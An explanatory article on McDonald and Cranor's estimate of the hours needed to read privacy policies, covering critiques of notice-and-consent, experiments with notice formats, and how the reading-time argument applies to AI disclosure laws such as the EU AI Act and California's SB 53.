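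Language models avoid the adoption problem because they can read the ordinary text without any help from the site. A model can read 4,000 words in seconds and answer a question about them. Tao and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both introduced AI tools for searching their own documents.

The accuracy of such readers is harder to judge. Wagner trained BERT, an early language model, to label the topic of each passage in a policy. It scored 85 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, but only 56 on passages about how long companies keep data. Some of the error comes from the texts themselves, since the legal experts who labelled the training passages often disagreed. Today's models are far more capable than BERT, so these scores are a poor guide to their accuracy. Pan and colleagues write that the field still lacks large sets of expert-labelled policies,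 which researchers need to test current models. They also warn that models may invent details. Xian and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the tables from banks' standard notices, then checked and corrected all the results by hand.

Software can nearly eliminate the time spent reading policies. Comparing policies, which the original estimate leaves out, would also take little time. People would still need time to check the software's answer and decide what to do. At one minute per site, 1,462 sites would take 24 hours a year, a tenth of the original estimate, and each additional minute per site would add another 24 hours. An assistant that raised only the unusual cases would take less of the user's time, but the user would have to trust it with the rest.

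Easier information may not change many decisions. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs, some with highlighting or plain-language explanations, then gave them a six-question quiz. The most successful design added a slide summary, but only 41.7% of the parents who saw it got at least five answers right on the first try, which was not significantly better than with plain text. In the three designs that let parents consent regardless of score, 97.3% of those who fell short of five agreed to the policy anyway. They had just seen the correct answers, so many of them may have found the terms acceptable. The app was also part of an experiment, and they had little to lose by agreeing.

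A software assistant can explain a long, ambiguous policy in a sentence, but the user still has to accept the policy or do without the service. The Australian regulator complained that such policies leave people no choice but to accept widespread sharing of their data, ACS reports. Companies also don't have to respect the preferences that users express through software. Browsers have long offered a "Do Not Track" setting that asks sites not to follow the user around the web. In Libert's audit, 7% of site policies mentioned the setting, and in 77% of those, the site said it would ignore it.

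## Why is the estimate cited against disclosure duties, including those for AI?

Some companies held that users who skip a privacy policy must not care much about privacy. McDonald and Cranor answered that websites should explain their practices in more usable ways, including ways that take less time to read. If companies can't do that, they wrote, "regulation may be necessary to provide basic privacy protections". They did not conclude that companies should disclose less, but they doubted that a disclosure duty, a legal requirement to give people information, would be enough. Adding text to policies that most people don't read makes a company more transparent but may have little other practical use.

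### The argument from infeasible reading

Later writers have used the estimate to argue more broadly that privacy notices cannot protect people, because a notice protects people only if they read it and nobody has time to read them all. They are criticizing notice and choice, which relies on users to read policies and favour the companies with better ones.

The estimate supports only the claim that nobody has time to read privacy policies, but it supports that claim well, which explains much of why it is cited. Anyone can check the arithmetic by multiplying 1,462 policies by ten minutes, and the conclusion would hold even if the result were much too high. A fifth of 244 hours is still about 49 hours, more than a full working week. In 2012, New Hampshire Public Radio cited the figure as evidence for internet users' feeling that they lack control, in a story about the FTC's plans to explore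 giving them more control.

The claim that notices protect only people who read all of them is weaker. Someone could read just the policies of the twenty sites that hold their most sensitive data, which would take three hours and twenty minutes a year at ten minutes each. A notice can also protect people who never open it if somebody else reads it and acts on it.

Even if the whole argument were sound, it wouldn't justify repealing disclosure duties. Most people already skip the policies, so repeal would save them almost no time. It would save money for the companies that write the policies, but the public would lose a written record of what those companies say they do.

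### What the critics want instead

Writers who agree that people can't read everything disagree about the remedy. The law professor Daniel Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that privacy law gives people notice and a chance to consent, then treats their consent as permission for almost any use of their data. Solove cites McDonald and Cranor for $781 billion in lost productivity if everyone read the policies. "Productivity" fits only the $617 billion for reading at work, since the rest is leisure time. (In the Spanish translation, Solove's *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento* (2013), the sum became "781 billones", which in Spanish means 781 trillion.)

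Solove uses the figure to illustrate a problem of scale. Even if every company wrote a short, clear policy, the total would still be too much to read, just as a student has too much to read when five or six professors each assign a reasonable amount for the same evening.

Another of Solove's objections would apply even if reading policies took no time. People reveal facts about themselves one at a time, and a company can combine two harmless facts to infer a sensitive one that the person never disclosed. Nobody can weigh that risk when revealing the first fact, however carefully they read the policy.

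Solove nevertheless regards notice and consent as a necessary part of privacy law, though he thinks it cannot be the main protection. The obvious alternative is for the law to decide which uses of data to allow, but this would take the choice away from people who would willingly trade their data for a service. According to Solove, the privacy frameworks that the FTC and the White House issued in 2012 were still based on notice and consent. The FTC asked for transparent practices and choices offered at a relevant time, and the White House asked for clear and simple choices.

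*Privacy and the Dark Side of Control*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, criticizes reliance on individual control, arguing that people cannot manage thousands of decisions about their data. It uses the mistaken figure of 76 working days, but the correct figure of about 30 would have supported the argument just as well.

The best-known attack on disclosure duties, by two other law professors, doesn't depend on the estimate. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) covers everything from mortgages and surgery to police warnings. It illustrates what they call the accumulation problem with an imaginary man, Chris, who reads every disclosure he meets in a day. He starts with the warnings on his medicine and the sticker on his toaster's cord. Later he reads a news site's 3,350-word terms of service and a pharmacy's 2,023-word privacy notice, and before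 dinner he falls asleep over the papers for refinancing his house. Like McDonald and Cranor's calculation, the example adds up what a person would have to read, but privacy policies are only a small part of the total.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) write in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". This is a case for fewer disclosure duties but not necessarily for less regulation, since one of their complaints is that disclosure drives out better rules. They propose no single replacement. Their later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), tells policymakers to work out which problems need a serious regulatory response and what kind would help. For privacy, that could mean strict limits on the use of data or no new rule at all.

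A high reading cost can also be an argument for more regulation. Regulators routinely consider the burden a rule places on companies. In *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, Corren (2023) proposes that they also consider the burden consent places on individuals, which includes gathering information, making the decision and living with the legal consequences. When that burden is high, Corren argues, companies probably have too much power and the regulator has probably done too little or acted ineffectively.

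Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, cites the 244 hours but asks for better disclosure. Brackin checked the privacy policies of 123 large companies for practices that are described specifically only in a regional section, such as one for California residents, and more vaguely in the main text. Possible cases turned up at 77 companies, or at 54 by a more conservative count. A reader in Ohio might reasonably skip the California section and never learn that the company sells everyone's data, though Brackin didn't measure whether people skip these sections. Brackin proposes that companies use the main text to describe practices that affect everyone and keep the regional sections for instructions on using local rights.

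### Whether better notices would work

The legal scholar Ryan Calo thinks critics have given up on notice too early. As Solove describes the proposal, Calo wants "visceral" notices that people experience directly, like the graphic warnings that American regulators tried to require on cigarette packets. Solove objects that most privacy harms, unlike cancer, are not easy to picture. He also sees a conflict between keeping a notice simple and explaining the consequences fully enough to be useful.

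McDonald and Cranor tested some alternatives with Reeder and other colleagues in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*. Between August and December 2008, 749 people each answered questions about one document. Some saw an ordinary policy from one of six companies. Others saw either a standardized report, which a tool called Privacy Finder generated from the company's machine-readable policy, or a layered notice, which gave a one-screen summary with a link to the full text.

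| Question | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | 91% | 2.3 minutes |
| Is there a link for leaving the email marketing list? | 61% | 4.7 minutes |
| May the company share your email address for marketing? | 60% | 5.3 minutes |
| May the company use your phone number for telemarketing? | 46% | 6.7 minutes |

Each question had three answers, so guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. Format made a large difference on the telemarketing question. With ordinary policies, 39% of people answered correctly, after an average of 8.2 minutes. Privacy Finder raised accuracy to 61% and cut the average time to 5.5 minutes. People reading layered notices took an average of 5.7 minutes, but only 28% answered correctly, apparently because few clicked through to the full policy when the summary didn't cover telemarketing.

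Saving time is not enough, because the layered notices were faster to use than ordinary policies but left people worse informed. Even the best format, Privacy Finder, did not save enough time to make reading everything practical. Finding the answer to the telemarketing question once at each of 1,462 sites would take 200 hours a year with ordinary policies and 134 with Privacy Finder.

McDonald and colleagues did not recommend that regulators impose any of these formats, and they called for rigorous testing of new ones. They noted that their study may have understated the value of a standard format, because each person saw only one document. A familiar layout should help more when people compare several companies. McDonald and colleagues also filed the study with the FTC's privacy roundtables.

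Cranor's group later developed a privacy "nutrition label", a simple table of the most important facts. Tkacik describes two encouraging experiments from Cranor's laboratory. In one, people who saw an app's privacy policy after downloading the app knew more about the policy than people who could see it only in the app store. In the other, people shown a short "Privacy Facts" notice tended to choose Android apps that looked more protective of privacy. Cranor advised testing every disclosure with users to make sure that they notice it, understand it and can act on it.

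Companies also have to be willing to use good designs. *A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 papers and found that people's understanding remains low and companies rarely adopt the designs. A company with poor practices has little reason to choose a label that makes them obvious. Useful labels may therefore depend on a disclosure duty, which is nearly the opposite of what critics of such duties conclude from the estimate.

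Shorter notices don't make the underlying choices easier. According to a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review, people dislike burdensome decisions more than they dislike disclosures. Choosing among 30 prescription drug plans is hard with or without a leaflet, because people don't know what medicine they will need.

### Readers other than the user

Some economists argue that a few careful readers can protect everyone, so the others could skip the reading. A seller usually can't tell who has read the terms, so if enough customers would leave over bad ones, it is more profitable to offer good terms to all.

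Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tested this idea in a 2014 study of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. That is probably too few to influence a seller. The share of readers is close to the 0.3% of Yahoo users who read its privacy policy in 2002, although software licences and privacy policies are different documents.

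*In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* (Hintze, 2017) offers a stronger defence, pointing out that regulators, journalists, researchers and campaigners do read privacy policies and can make trouble for a company whose practices are poor. Shortening the text for consumers, the group least likely to read it, removes details that these professionals need. Writing a policy also forces a company to find out what data it collects and where they go. Hintze, formerly Microsoft's chief privacy counsel, has professional reasons to defend long policies, but the FTC's case against GeoCities shows the value of a written promise. A single investigator who compares the promise with the company's conduct can protect millions of people.

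Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, likewise separates notice from consent. Privacy notices are among the few established tools for making data practices visible, and Susser sees no reason to give them up just because clicking "I agree" has failed as a form of consent.

But professionals can only work with the information in the policy. *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, a study by Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues including McDonald and Cranor, compared how privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and ordinary internet users answered nine questions about a set of policies. The groups agreed on some practices, such as certain kinds of data collection. They often disagreed on data sharing, and so did the experts among themselves. Expert reading is much more useful when the law requires policies to be precise as well as published.

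### Disclosure duties for AI

The estimate itself seems to appear rarely in debates about AI disclosure. The argument behind it is easy to extend to AI, but whether it applies depends on who has to read the disclosed information.

| Law | Main readers | What they receive | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who encounter an AI system or its output | Short notices and labels | 2 August 2026 |
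| California's rules on automated decisions | People subject to an important decision | An explanation and, in many cases, a way to opt out | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Regulators, researchers and journalists | Safety plans, model reports and incident reports | 1 January 2026 |

Article 50 requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to label deepfakes. Companies must give this information clearly and no later than the first interaction or exposure, which fits Cranor's finding that timing matters. AI-generated content must also carry a machine-readable mark, which software can check without taking the user's time.

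The ten-word notice "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person" takes about two and a half seconds to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the 1,462 sites in McDonald and Cranor's model showed it once a year, reading it every time would take about an hour. Labels on content can take more time in total because people see them repeatedly. Reading a hundred five-word labels a day would take two minutes, or about 12 hours a year. That is still a twentieth of the original estimate, and people would probably stop noticing the labels long before the time became a burden.

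California's rules on automated decisions come closer to the original problem. They cover businesses that use software to replace or largely replace human judgment in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. The business must explain beforehand what the system is for and how it works. Twenty such notices a year, at 500 words each, would take 40 minutes to read. Deciding whether to opt out is harder, since an applicant usually can't tell whether a human would treat them better. The rules may also do little for people outside California. Brackin found companies describing some practices, including automated profiling, in specific terms only in regional sections of their policies.

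Reading time is a poor objection to a law like SB 53, which can protect people who never read the documents it makes developers publish. The law requires developers of advanced AI models to publish a report when they release a new one and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. If a thousand specialists each read ten reports of 50,000 words, it would take them about 33,000 hours in total, less than a millionth of the 53.8 billion hours in McDonald and Cranor's estimate.

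A better objection comes from Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account of the Clery Act, which requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics. The rules count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, and colleges report totals instead of rates. An expert who audits the reports had never found a college that fully complied. Colleges that encourage students to report crimes also look more dangerous. SB 53 could create a similar problem, because a developer that searches hard for dangerous behaviour in its models will have more to report than one that barely looks.
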